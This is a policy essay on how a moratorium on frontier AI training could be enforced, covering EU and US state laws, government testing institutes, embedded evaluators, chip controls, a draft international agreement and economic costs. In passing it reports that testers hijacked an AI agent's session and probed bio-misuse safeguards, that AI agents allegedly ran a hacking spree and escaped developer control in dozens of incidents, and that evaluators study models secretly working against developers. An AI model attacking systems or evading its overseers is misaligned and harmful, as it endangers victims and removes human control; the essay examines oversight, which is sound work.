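The EU's AI Act presumes that a general-purpose model poses a "systemic risk" if its training used more than 10^25 FLOP. Developers of such models must assess and reduce the models' dangers, protect them from theft and report serious incidents, but the threshold doesn't ban larger training runs. A developer must notify the Commission within two weeks of reaching the threshold or learning that it will, so officials may hear about a large run before it ends.

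A developer whose model exceeds the threshold can argue that it is harmless despite its size, and the Commission can add a model below the threshold to the list. The Commission also selects a scientific panel of up to 60 independent experts, which can send it a formal alert about a dangerous model but can't restrict anything itself. The Commission may then investigate, demand documents and test the model, or appoint experts to test it.

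The Commission can also change the number without a new law, through a "delegated act" that takes effect unless the European Parliament or the member states' governments object within three months, or six if they extend the deadline. Although this is fast for European legislation, it is slow for a moratorium, because better training methods would keep weakening the limit in the meantime.

The Act describes developers' duties broadly, so the Commission invited outsiders to write a more detailed Code of Practice. Thirteen independent chairs and vice-chairs, including the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio, ran four working groups and wrote the text. The Commission counted more than 1,000 participants, including developers, small companies, academics, copyright holders and campaigners. After an opening meeting in September 2024, the chairs published three drafts and then a final version in July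 2025, about ten weeks late.

Developers had an advantage in this process because the chairs held separate workshops with them. Two lobbying watchdogs, Corporate Europe Observatory and LobbyControl, complained in *Coded for Privileged Access* (2025) that other participants were limited to much larger meetings, where they submitted questions online and voted on each other's. The workshops had a reasonable justification, since only developers know whether a proposed test would work on their systems, but they also gave developers a chance to argue for weaker duties.

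The companies won some of these arguments. The first draft's list of systemic risks included large-scale discrimination and the use of AI to automate AI research. The final list of risks that every signatory must examine has only four: chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons; loss of control; cyberattacks; and harmful manipulation. Signatories must also look for other risks, but they have more say over which ones matter. Automated research would have been useful to keep, because it is one of the four dangers for which Amodei now wants a power to block models.

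Several companies had objected to compulsory outside testing, but the final code still requires it for the most advanced models. A developer can skip the testing if its new model is at least as safe as one already assessed, or if the developer looked early for qualified evaluators and found none. The second exception could matter a great deal while there are so few evaluators.

One promise in the code resembles a moratorium on a single model. Signatories agree to continue developing, selling or using a model only if they judge its systemic risks acceptable. Each company writes its own criteria for "acceptable", although it must send them to the Commission. A company with lax criteria could therefore keep its promise and continue a run that its rivals would stop.

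Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, OpenAI and the French developer Mistral signed the code. xAI signed only the chapter on safety and security. Meta refused, arguing that the code created legal uncertainty and went beyond the Act. A company that doesn't sign must still obey the Act and show the Commission in some other way that it does.

### What the American states require

California's main frontier AI law, *SB 53*, took effect in January 2026. It covers models trained with more than 10^26 operations, and its heaviest duties apply to developers with annual revenue above $500 million. These companies must publish a safety framework and follow it, but they choose its thresholds and decide how to test for them. They don't have to use outside evaluators, though they must disclose how far they did.

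The state receives some information that the public doesn't. The law firm O'Melveny notes that large developers must regularly send the Office of Emergency Services their assessments of catastrophic risk from using models internally. They must also report critical safety incidents within 15 days, or within 24 hours if people are in imminent danger. The attorney general can seek penalties of up to $1 million per violation.

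An earlier version of California's SB 53 would have required annual third-party audits from 2030. The California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection said the delay would give the young auditing industry time to grow. Legislators dropped the audits, and the committee described the result as "a very light-touch approach".

The first public dispute under the law came within weeks. A watchdog group claimed that OpenAI had broken the law by violating its own safety commitments when it released its coding model GPT-5.3-Codex. OpenAI told Fortune (2026) that it was confident it had complied. Such disputes are awkward for a law that relies on companies' own frameworks, because the company that wrote a commitment knows best which interpretation suits it. Relying on these frameworks also gives companies a reason to write vague commitments.

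In September 2026 California added SB 813, a law on outside experts. Its sponsor, state senator Jerry McNerney, called it a "landmark law" that establishes independent evaluations of AI, and his office described the framework as voluntary. The signed text, reproduced in GovBuddy's *SB 813* (2026), expressly does not require anyone to hire a verifier or undergo an audit before developing or selling AI. GovBuddy's summary describes a new state commission, but the signed law doesn't create one.

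The law instead requires California's Government Operations Agency to decide who qualifies as an independent verification organisation. The agency has until 1 January 2028 to write the criteria and a procedure for suspending verifiers. It must consult working groups that include safety experts and engineers from competing AI companies. Verifiers will report to the state each year, starting no sooner than 12 months after they qualify. If the agency takes until the deadline, the first reports may not arrive before 2029.

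A verifier may take payment at market rates from the company it assesses, as long as the payment doesn't depend on the result. This rules out the most obvious kind of bribe, but the company still chooses the verifier, which was the problem in Gujarat.

Companies also have less reason to volunteer for verification than under an earlier draft of the bill. According to the digests in CalMatters' *SB 813* (2026), that draft would have let private bodies certify models. In a lawsuit over injury or property damage, the court would have presumed that the developer of a certified model took reasonable care, unless the victim proved otherwise. Under the signed law, an audit is relevant evidence but not conclusive. Removing the presumption protects victims from a worthless certificate, but it also removes the main incentive to hire a verifier.

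A companion law, AB 1405, creates a state registry of AI auditors with standards for independence, transparency and integrity, as CIO Dive reported. It has the same gap as SB 813, because it regulates auditors without requiring developers to use them.

New York's RAISE Act, as legislators passed it in June 2025, would have barred large developers from releasing any model that created an unreasonable risk of critical harm. Governor Kathy Hochul negotiated amendments that replaced the ban with disclosure duties much like California's. Developers will have to report safety incidents within 72 hours to a new office in the state's financial regulator. The act takes effect in January 2027.

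Illinois's SB 315 requires the annual audits that California dropped. Because the audits are mandatory, it is the most interesting of the state laws for anyone who wants outside checks. How much the audits reveal will depend on who picks the auditor and what the auditor is allowed to see. An annual audit also can't catch much during a three-month training run unless the auditor happens to be there during the run.

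### Voluntary testing in Washington and London

In the one-page White House accord of 29 September 2026, OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, SpaceXAI and Nvidia promised to monitor what their systems can do and whether those systems follow human intentions, according to NPR's *This is how evaluators test if an AI model is safe* (2026). They also promised to work with "an independent external auditor or evaluator". Trump called the accord "morally binding". It sets no rules for how the reviews should work, so a company could comply by hiring an evaluator for a week and showing it very little.

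The United States and Britain, the two governments with the most experienced testers, also rely on companies' consent. Each has an institute that tests models before release under agreements with developers. The US Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), part of the Commerce Department, began in 2023 as the US AI Safety Institute. Britain founded its institute the same year and now calls it the AI Security Institute (AISI).

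These agreements can give testers very good access. OpenAI's *Working with US CAISI and UK AISI* (2025) describes how CAISI found two security flaws in ChatGPT Agent, a product that operates a computer for its user. CAISI combined the flaws with a way of hijacking the AI itself and could take over the agent's session about half the time. OpenAI fixed the flaws within one business day. UK AISI looked for ways around the safeguards against biological misuse. OpenAI gave its testers unreleased prototypes and let them read the reasoning of the model that monitors for dangerous requests. The testers sent back more than a dozen detailed reports.

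So government employees can find faults that a leading developer has missed, but the company fixed those faults voluntarily. Neither institute can demand a model, publish confidential findings against the developer's wishes or order a stop. In the United States, BIS, another part of the Commerce Department, can cut off foreigners' access to a model, as it did with Fable 5. Export law doesn't require BIS to consult CAISI's testers first, even though they know much more about AI models than export officials do.

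Better access would not make test results fully reliable. Alex Mallen of Redwood Research told NPR it was very difficult to know whether results meant much outside the particular settings tested. Anka Reuel, who studies evaluation at Stanford, said results became less reliable as testers moved from one model to systems of several agents. "It's a mess," she said. A government that based a stop order on such a test should expect the developer's lawyers to cite these doubts.

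### The evaluators who were to have employees' access

In September 2026, Anthropic and OpenAI promised embedded evaluators much more than government testers get, including nearly the same access as an employee. Amodei said the evaluators should be able to publish their main findings "without editorial control", and OpenAI promised them "editorial independence".

In private negotiations, Anthropic and OpenAI were still seeking strict control over what evaluators could publish as late as 5 October, according to two people familiar with the talks cited in Reuters' *Behind AI industry's call for independent reviews*. The companies feared that evaluators would take trade secrets to rivals, and one idea was to have company employees watch them work. Anthropic said this account did not accurately describe all its discussions. It now lets evaluators it has worked with before decide what to publish,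 but reserves the right to approve reports from new ones. OpenAI said it redacts confidential information but does not ask to approve whole reports.

Trade secrets make disclosure difficult because the same fact may both help a rival and show that a model is dangerous. For example, a description of how a developer rewards its agents during reinforcement learning could explain why they pursue targets nobody gave them, but it could also save a competitor months of work. An agency could read that description in confidence and act on it. If developers report only to the public, redacting the description hides the evidence from everyone outside the company.

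Anthropic's first embedded evaluator is Faculty, the AI business of the consulting firm Accenture, and Anthropic will pay for the work directly. Accenture and Anthropic already run a joint business group, as Tom's Guide's *OpenAI and Anthropic have a plan to stop AI from going rogue* reports, and each expects to invest at least $1 billion in AI safety over five years. Evaluators had asked in an open letter that no one assess a laboratory with which they have significant other business. More than 200 researchers have signed a public letter setting minimum conditions for embedded evaluations, including broad access and protection from retaliation. Anthropic is also discussing pilots with nonprofits that would use their own money, which would be a better test of its promise.

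OpenAI announced four assessors on 16 November, in OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments*. Each has different terms.

| Assessor | What it will examine | Important limits |
|---|---|---|
| Apollo Research | Whether models could secretly work against their developer, and whether safeguards would notice | OpenAI selects which staff it may interview and can withhold information |
| METR | Misbehaviour in OpenAI's largest reinforcement-learning run | The scope is narrower than METR had proposed |
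| Transluce | Whether OpenAI's own alignment tests catch deception and similar faults | OpenAI approves the team and decides each request for access |
| Goodfire | The internal workings of models during training | Its findings are mainly for OpenAI's researchers |

Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* describes a six-week pilot, starting in early December, in which Transluce staff will work with a handful of models, including at least one that OpenAI uses only internally. They take no payment, but OpenAI covers the computing costs. Transluce writes that its access "is not comparable" to an employee's. It will publish which requests OpenAI refused and whether redactions affected its conclusions.

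The agreement bars Transluce from publishing results about internal-only models. This is the pilot's most damaging restriction for a moratorium, because a model in training has not been released. OpenAI's board-level Safety and Security Committee will get the complete findings, and it can halt a release under commitments OpenAI made to the attorneys general of California and Delaware in 2025.

Apollo has more time, with a team of six inside OpenAI for four months. It will look for evidence on four claims, including that training did not reward models for subverting their developers and that OpenAI could detect the reasoning behind any attempt to do so. Apollo can publish what employees tell its team only if OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo can establish it independently. It may also report when OpenAI refuses to confirm something.

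Employees may also be afraid to talk to outside evaluators. In October OpenAI fired three employees for breaking its rules on sensitive information. Two of them, Mikita Balesni and Tomek Korbak, believe they were fired over how they had communicated with outside evaluators, according to CNBC's *AIs quiet safety gatekeepers are stepping into the spotlight* (2026). OpenAI disputes this. Either way, evaluators learn much of what matters from casual conversation, and employees who worry about their jobs will talk to them less.

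Mother Jones' *OpenAI's "independent assessment" doesn't look independent at all* (2026) argues that an independent investigation would not give OpenAI the final say over so much of what the assessors examine. NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) likewise found the programme much more restrictive than Altman's promise of "employee level" access. Mowshowitz (2026) makes the same complaint in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* but is glad that the pilot exists, because OpenAI started it voluntarily and the assessors are credible. That seems the right verdict on a first attempt, but the pilot would be a poor model for a law.

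An earlier investigation shows how depending on a company's goodwill affects evaluators. METR and Redwood planned to spend two days at OpenAI after the Hugging Face attack but spent six, over three visits. They received a more complete set of the agents' transcripts only on the last visit, after pointing out gaps. Reuters reported that they stood by their findings and praised the access they eventually got. They also acknowledged that the risk of deterring companies from inviting evaluators after future incidents had shaped their drafting and redaction decisions. Evaluators with a legal right to enter would not have to worry about being invited back.

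### What bank examiners can do

The Office of the Comptroller of the Currency, the US agency that supervises national banks, already stations teams of examiners at the largest ones all year. The banks pay for this through compulsory fees, but they can't choose their examiners or refuse to show them their records. If examiners find unsafe practices, the office can order the bank to stop.

Embedded evaluators at AI companies have none of these powers, but they have the advantage of being allowed to publish their findings. Bank examiners' findings are normally secret, partly because a bad report could start a run on the bank. A frontier AI developer has no depositors who might panic, although its shareholders might, so a law could combine the examiner's right of access with a duty to publish a summary.

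Giving examiners full access isn't enough if nobody acts on what they find. When Silicon Valley Bank collapsed in March 2023, it had 31 open warnings from its supervisors at the Federal Reserve, about three times as many as similar banks. The Federal Reserve's own review concluded that the supervisors had seen serious weaknesses but failed to make the bank fix them quickly enough. A moratorium law that borrowed from banking should therefore set deadlines for acting on findings. For example, a serious finding by an evaluator might automatically halt the training run after a week unless an official gave written reasons for letting it continue.

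### When a company refuses

Nobody has yet tested these arrangements by refusing to stop a dangerous run. The companies that paused in 2026 did so voluntarily, and Anthropic obeyed the June order on Fable 5 while disputing it. Meta refused to sign the European code, but that is a weaker test because signing was optional.

California opened a formal investigation into the Hugging Face attack in September and sent OpenAI a subpoena, a legal demand for evidence. On 16 November Attorney General Rob Bonta sued the company. The suit accuses OpenAI of stonewalling, according to Johnson's *California sues OpenAI over AI agents’ summer hacking spree* (2026). The complaint describes OpenAI's answers as "just a smattering of publicly available information", blog posts and redacted messages (The Vanguard USA, *California AG Rob Bonta Sues OpenAI Over AI Agent Attacks*, 2026). It also alleges at least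 80 incidents in which OpenAI lost control of its agents.

No court has examined these claims. OpenAI replied that it had made an extensive and transparent effort to address the problem, and that the suit singled it out for something every major laboratory has found. If the state is right about the subpoena, even an official with legal power to demand evidence can struggle to get it. An evaluator whose access depends on a contract is in a much weaker position.

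California's suit against OpenAI relies on public nuisance law and the state's Unfair Competition Law, according to CBS News' *California AG sues OpenAI over Hugging Face hack*. Public nuisance law covers activities that endanger the community, and plaintiffs have used it against polluting factories and opioid makers. Associated Press' *California Sues OpenAI, Seeking Court-Ordered Changes After the Hugging Face Hack* (2026) reports that Attorney General Bonta wants a judge to order OpenAI to change its practices and give up any profits from risky practices. Such an order could in principle restrict how OpenAI trains and tests its models, which neither SB 53 nor SB 813 lets an official do directly. But a judge would have to write the technical limits, probably by choosing between proposals from each side's experts.

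Suppose METR concludes this winter that OpenAI's largest training run is producing a dangerous model, but OpenAI disagrees and continues. METR could publish its conclusion, subject to OpenAI's redactions. California could seek a fine if OpenAI had broken its own framework, and the European Commission could prepare to keep the model off the European market. CAISI could offer to test the model, and BIS might write a letter barring foreigners from using it once it was finished. Training could continue throughout, unless OpenAI's own managers or board stopped it or a judge in San Francisco intervened.

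## Can one country's moratorium work if others keep training?

An American moratorium would not bind anyone in China. Brookings objected in 2023 that governments and companies abroad would keep building large models, and that the United States would lose the related know-how and jobs. It also argued that a country at the forefront can use its knowledge to find and reduce the risks. In a September essay quoted in Qian's *Why the US May Never Feel Comfortable Pacing*, Amodei warns that democracies can slow down only by as much as American companies are ahead, or projects tied to the Chinese Communist Party will overtake them.

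American companies might also move their training to other countries, where they could keep competing but the US government could no longer supervise them. At worst, a moratorium would stop only the developers that the United States could regulate. The harm would depend on the size of the American lead, whether companies could really move, and how much the United States can slow its rivals.

### How far behind are the Chinese developers?

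Every model at the frontier since 2023 has come from the United States, according to the capabilities index of Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI progress. Up to December 2025, Chinese models trailed by an average of seven months, with gaps ranging from four to 14 months.

The gap between Chinese and American models probably narrowed in 2026, but it may now be widening again. Epoch AI finds that since January the best open-weight models, which anyone can download, have trailed the best closed ones by four months on average, and many of the strongest open models are Chinese. Tom's Hardware's *Beijing’s AI ambitions are under threat as models may fall behind* cites an Epoch estimate that GLM 5.3, a Chinese model, is six to seven months behind Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5. The article suggests the gap could reach nine months, because Chinese developers are losing access to rented chips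 and American companies are making their models harder to copy.

Test scores are harder to interpret because the gap between American and Chinese models depends on the test. Bloomberg Intelligence put the gap at 3 per cent in October on LiveBench, a set of questions and puzzles, down from 15 per cent earlier in the year, according to The Business Times' *US lead in AI over China narrows after DeepSeek gains* (2026). But on the Artificial Analysis index, which combines many tests, the best Chinese model scored 47 in late November and the best American one 65, a gap of 28 per cent.

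These percentages are a poor guide for a moratorium. When the best models already score above 80 out of 100, the leader can't score much higher than the others, so a small difference in scores can represent months of work. A government planning a moratorium needs to know the gap in months, which most estimates put between four and nine. These estimates compare released models, though, and developers in both countries may have stronger unreleased ones.

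Qian asked people in Washington how large a lead the United States would need before it could slow down, and nobody had a clear answer. Qian thinks they worry about Chinese advantages that matter little over a short period. For example, China generates about twice as much electricity as the United States but lacks the advanced chips to use it for AI. Of 100 Chinese-origin AI researchers who worked at American institutions in 2019, 87 still did in 2025. This is good evidence against a sudden Chinese leap during a stop of several months. It's weaker evidence about a ban lasting years, because researchers who could no longer do frontier work in America would have a new reason to leave.

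### Could American companies train abroad?

Current rules leave an American developer several ways to move a training run abroad, such as renting chips in Asia. HeadTopics' *Trump and Xi Show Warmth at APEC* reports that the November export rule exempts American companies from its licence requirement in Singapore, Malaysia and three other countries. Tom's Hardware adds that data centres in the region now have spare capacity because Chinese customers can no longer rent it so easily. The rule was aimed at China, but it may have made it easier for an American company to avoid a moratorium.

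Moving the model itself would be even easier, since the weights fit on a portable drive. In January 2025 the Biden administration issued a rule requiring a licence to export the weights of closed models trained with more than 10^26 operations. In May, two days before companies had to comply, the Trump administration announced the rule's repeal. The Commerce Department could still send a developer an individual letter, as it did with Fable 5, but it would have to act before the weights left the country.

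Investment rules wouldn't prevent companies from moving their training abroad either. A Treasury rule in force since January 2025 bars Americans from investing in Chinese developers of AI systems trained with more than 10^25 operations. It is aimed at China, so it wouldn't stop an American company from building a laboratory in Abu Dhabi.

People are harder to control than chips, but the United States already regulates some of what its citizens do abroad. Its anti-bribery law covers American companies and citizens worldwide. Americans also need the Energy Department's authorisation before they help many foreign nuclear programmes. Courts presume that a statute applies only inside the country unless Congress clearly says otherwise, so a moratorium law should state that it covers foreign subsidiaries and Americans working overseas. The law still couldn't bind foreign researchers who returned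 to their own countries.

Congress could reduce the incentive to leave by banning the sale in the United States of any model trained in breach of the moratorium. A company that moved abroad to keep training would then lose its American customers. Moving would hardly be worth the trouble if the moratorium lasted only a few months. Companies would have more reason to move if it lasted several years, particularly if another government offered cheap power and a friendly regulator.

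### What control of chips adds

The United States can slow its rivals while its own developers wait, because a few factories make nearly all advanced AI chips. Barnett notes that the memory and lithography machines for these chips also come from a few suppliers, and that new ways of making chips have historically taken decades to mature. Several of the important suppliers are in allied countries, so Washington would need those countries' help.

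Chhabra (2025), testifying to the Senate for Anthropic, called access to chips and chipmaking tools the "single most significant, controllable factor" that could let China close the gap. Anthropic competes with Chinese developers and gains if they have fewer chips. But the claim has some support. Zhipu AI, which makes the GLM models, has reportedly delayed releases because it has less access to advanced chips.

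Chip controls have drawbacks and limits. DeepSeek is trying to switch to Huawei's chips, and a long embargo gives Chinese companies a strong reason to improve them. China can also retaliate. Its commerce ministry threatened countermeasures against the November rule, and its suspension of a ban on exporting gallium, germanium and antimony to the United States was due to expire later that month, according to The Straits Times' *Xi embraces Trump as China’s best option to contain chip row*. The policy also depends on the president. Trump told Fox News in November that he might let Nvidia sell its Blackwell chips to China in a few years, when newer chips are more advanced, according to HeadTopics. During a moratorium, Nvidia might sell fewer chips to American developers and would then press harder for permission to sell them elsewhere.

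Belfield would also use chips as a reward. Under his proposed Secure Chips Agreement, a country could import the most advanced chips only if it followed the safeguards of an international AI agency. This would give countries such as Malaysia a strong reason to adopt and enforce limits on training. China would have less reason to join if it expected its own chips to catch up.

### What an American stop could achieve alone

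The United States might still be ahead after a short moratorium. This table shows how many months of its lead would remain if American progress stopped completely and Chinese developers continued at the same pace.

| Length of stop | If the lead is 4 months | If it is 7 months | If it is 9 months |
|---|---|---|---|
| Six weeks | 2.6 | 5.6 | 7.6 |
| Three months | 1 | 4 | 6 |
| Six months | 2 behind | 1 | 3 |
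| One year | 8 behind | 5 behind | 3 behind |

A six-week delay like Anthropic's looks short enough to keep American developers ahead on any of these estimates, but a year looks too long. They would lose less ground than the table shows if they kept finding better algorithms, and they might recover some of it soon after restarting. Still, pausing for a false alarm would shrink their lead and leave less time to pause for a real danger.

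Chinese developers may also depend on American progress. The Korea Times' *As world debates risks of AI, China closes technology gap with US* (2026) reports that on 8 September the FBI, the National Security Agency and the federal cybersecurity agency accused them of extracting capabilities from advanced American models through distillation. Several leading Chinese laboratories deny that distillation explains their gains. If the agencies are right about how much copying matters, Chinese progress would slow once it reached the level of the last American model before the moratorium.

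Copying could explain a fairly steady gap between American and Chinese models, but so could Chinese developers doing their own research with fewer chips. Nobody has seen how fast Chinese developers progress without a leader to follow, so nobody knows how much a US moratorium would slow them. The United States can also get part of that slowdown without a moratorium, by making its models harder to distil.

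Even if rivals didn't slow down, a moratorium in the United States would delay the first model more capable than today's, because an American company would otherwise probably build it. The delay would roughly equal the American lead, about half a year. It would be valuable if researchers used the time to develop better safeguards and Chinese developers adopted them. Otherwise, an equally dangerous model would still arrive after the delay, built by a company that American officials can't inspect.

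The most ambitious hope for a national moratorium is that it leads to an international one. A precedent is biological weapons, which President Nixon renounced in November 1969 without waiting for the Soviet Union. His decision helped to produce a treaty banning them, which both countries had signed by 1972. But the Soviet Union then secretly expanded its programme, and the treaty had no inspections that might have caught it. An AI moratorium with working chip records and inspections would at least give negotiators a system to copy.

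### A draft agreement to stop everyone

The most detailed plan for a worldwide stop comes from Scher, Abecassis and colleagues (2025), in *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*. They estimate that if only the United States paused, the nearest Chinese company might catch up in around six months. If the United States and China both stopped but nobody enforced the ban elsewhere, the next developer would probably catch up in a couple of years. Their agreement would therefore start with those two countries and bring in as many others as possible, with sanctions for those that refused.

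Its limits are much stricter than anything in the American bills:

- Nobody could train a new model with more than 10^24 operations.
- Nobody could give a model that already existed more than 10^23 operations of further training.
- Any run above 10^22 operations would need approval and monitoring.
- Nobody could keep computing power greater than that of 16 Nvidia H100 chips outside a monitored site. Sixteen of these chips cost about $500,000 in 2025.

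The highest limit in the agreement proposed by Scher and colleagues is a hundredth of the FRONTIER Act's threshold. They estimate that training DeepSeek-R1, a model that anyone could download in early 2025, took about 4 × 10^24 operations, so the agreement would forbid training it again from scratch. They chose low limits because nobody knows how much training makes a model dangerous, and they call their numbers best guesses.

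The limits on training and chips fit together. At the 40 per cent efficiency assumed in earlier examples, 16 H100s perform 6.4 × 10^15 useful operations a second. An unmonitored cluster of the largest legal size would therefore need

10^24 ÷ (6.4 × 10^15) = 1.6 × 10^8 seconds, or about five years,

to reach the main limit. It could reach the 10^22 limit in 18 days, so somebody could break the approval rule in secret but would find it very slow to break the main one. The draft also deals with low-precision arithmetic. Developers would have to count either the raw number of operations or the equivalent in a standard 16-bit format, whichever was higher.

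Better algorithms would weaken these limits, so the draft restricts research as well. Scher and colleagues cite an estimate that the transformer, the design behind today's language models, alone cut the computation needed for a given ability by a factor of 7.2. Another discovery like that could undermine the agreement with little warning. The draft would ban research on making general-purpose AI more capable or on defeating the monitoring, and training runs above 10^22 operations could use only approved methods. Narrow systems such as self-driving cars would be exempt.

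A technical body would run the agreement under a council of the United States and China. In an emergency, its director could change the training limits immediately, much faster than Congress or the European Union could act, and the change would last 30 days. The council would approve surprise inspections, but its decisions need consensus, so under this wording either country could block an inspection on its own territory. Each country would therefore rely heavily on its own satellites and spies.

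The two governments would have to make most of this law at home. In the United States, that would mean at least the following.

| Part of the draft | What the country would have to enforce | What American law would need |
|---|---|---|
| Training | The three limits on operations | A ban, and a permit system for runs below the main limit |
| Chips | No large clusters outside monitored sites | Duties to declare chips, and powers to search for them and move them |
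| Research | No work on forbidden methods | A prohibition that could survive a First Amendment challenge |
| Verification | Access for inspectors and interviews with researchers | Rights of entry, and protection for whistleblowers |
| Trade | No AI chips for countries outside the agreement | Wider export controls |

The research ban would be the hardest to pass and defend. A treaty needs a two-thirds vote in the Senate, and it can't override the Bill of Rights. The first, second and fourth rows overlap with what a purely national moratorium would need, so Congress could start with those.

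Another weakness, which Scher and colleagues acknowledge, is that the agreement would let people keep using existing models, on the assumption that these aren't yet dangerous enough to need controls on their use. If models can already do much of the work of AI research, that assumption is wrong, and governments would have to monitor how people use AI as well as how they train it. Amodei wrote in September that AI had begun to help build its successors, so the draft may need tougher rules than it did in 2025. Scher and colleagues also concede that the agreement would mean giving up the American lead and that the political will for it doesn't exist.

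### What have Washington and Beijing agreed?

Trump and Xi Jinping have agreed to talk about dangerous AI, but nothing they have announced would limit training. At their September summit in Washington, they agreed to set up a channel for warning each other about serious incidents. The White House said they had also agreed to call the technology "super intelligence", according to CBS News' *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel* (2026).

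Paul Triolo, a consultant on Chinese technology policy, said in VOA's *US, China plan AI incident channel* that for the channel to work well, both governments would first have to make their large AI companies report serious incidents, then agree on which ones to pass on. This supports the idea that national rules come before international ones, although reporting an incident is a much smaller commitment than stopping a training run. Chris McGuire, a former National Security Council official, thinks the September results may be close to the most that US-China relations allow. He said cooperation is harder because China is close enough behind the US to believe it can catch up.

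On 10 November Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said that the United States and China expected to exchange best practices for testing advanced models before release, according to HeadTopics' *Scott Bessent Previews US-China AI Dialogue Ahead of Shenzhen Talks* (2026). This could be useful for a moratorium, because two countries that test models in the same way could more easily agree on when to let training resume.

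Trump and Xi met again in Shenzhen on 19 November. Xi called for closer coordination to prevent security risks and keep AI under human control. Trump told the wider Asia-Pacific meeting there that AI required caution, but that the United States opposed and would not allow any "globalist" regulation of it, as Veja's *O pedido de Xi Jinping aos EUA* reports. Bessent later said the two leaders had agreed that humans should always be involved in military decisions that use AI, according to Rediff's *Humans Will Always Control AI In Military Situations* (2026). In its account, China promised more cooperation on AI but announced no major breakthrough. The Straits Times' *Trump, Xi signal closeness in Shenzhen even as trade, tech disputes linger* reports that Trump and Xi expect to meet again in December at the G20 summit in Miami.

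Xi's words suggest that China might discuss limits, but he gives up nothing by saying them while Trump rejects limits. An American president could test Xi's sincerity by offering a short joint pause with inspections. Until one does, showing that China would refuse is as hard as showing that it would agree.

### What would the delay cost?

Brookings warned that a moratorium would delay benefits in drug development, medical diagnosis, weather forecasting, education and legal services, but gave no figures. Economists' forecasts of what AI might add to the economy give a rough idea of the cost of waiting, though they differ widely. Daron Acemoglu calculated in *The Simple Macroeconomics of AI* (2024) that AI would raise American productivity by at most about 0.7 per cent over ten years. Goldman Sachs suggested in 2023 that it could add about 1.5 percentage points a year to productivity growth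 for a decade.

If the gains arrived evenly, a six-month delay would leave output about 0.035 per cent lower on Acemoglu's figures and 0.75 per cent lower on Goldman's. In a $30 trillion economy, that is roughly $10 billion or $225 billion a year until the gains caught up. Both forecasts predate today's models, and Acemoglu's may well prove too low. But the calculation assumes a moratorium would delay all the gains from AI, when people could keep using existing models and finding new uses for them.

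No accepted estimate exists of how many deaths a delay would cause. About 60 million people die each year. If, for illustration, better models would eventually prevent 1 per cent of those deaths, reaching that point six months later would mean about 300,000 more deaths. In a world of eight billion people, a moratorium that caused this delay would still save lives on average if it lowered the chance of human extinction by more than 1 in 27,000. If AI could prevent half of all deaths, the threshold would be about 1 in 500. Many supporters of a moratorium think the danger of extinction is far greater than either number, but they still have to show that a moratorium would reduce it, which is uncertain if China continues training.

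Some medical research could continue under a moratorium. AlphaFold 2, which greatly improved the prediction of protein structures, took about 3 × 10^21 operations to train, by outside estimates. Even the strict international draft would let researchers train such a system without asking permission.

Investors would lose money too, though it's hard to say how much. Private investors put $285.9 billion into American AI, according to the Stanford report summarised by Caixin Global (2026), but a moratorium would strand only part of such spending. If a developer had a million chips that cost $30,000 each and lost their value evenly over five years, leaving them all idle for six months would waste about $3 billion. Using them to serve customers would recover some of that. A ban without an end date could do much more damage, because companies have planned data centres, and borrowed to build them,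 expecting each generation of models to be larger than the last.

The loss of customers to open-weight models might last longer. If these models kept improving at their recent pace, they would match the best American ones about four months into a stop. Companies could then download free models as good as those OpenAI and Anthropic were allowed to sell. Cheap Chinese models were already gaining users before any moratorium. They may not stay cheap, since Bloomberg Intelligence expects China's AI industry could remain unprofitable until 2030, but a few years of low prices would be enough to take many customers.

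Open weights also make a unilateral moratorium riskier. Nobody can recall a model once people have downloaded it, and users can remove its safeguards. The United States could forbid American companies to release such models and ban Chinese ones at home, but people in other countries would still have the Chinese models. If the next level of ability is dangerous, a long American moratorium that China doesn't join could mean that the first model to reach it is one anybody can download.
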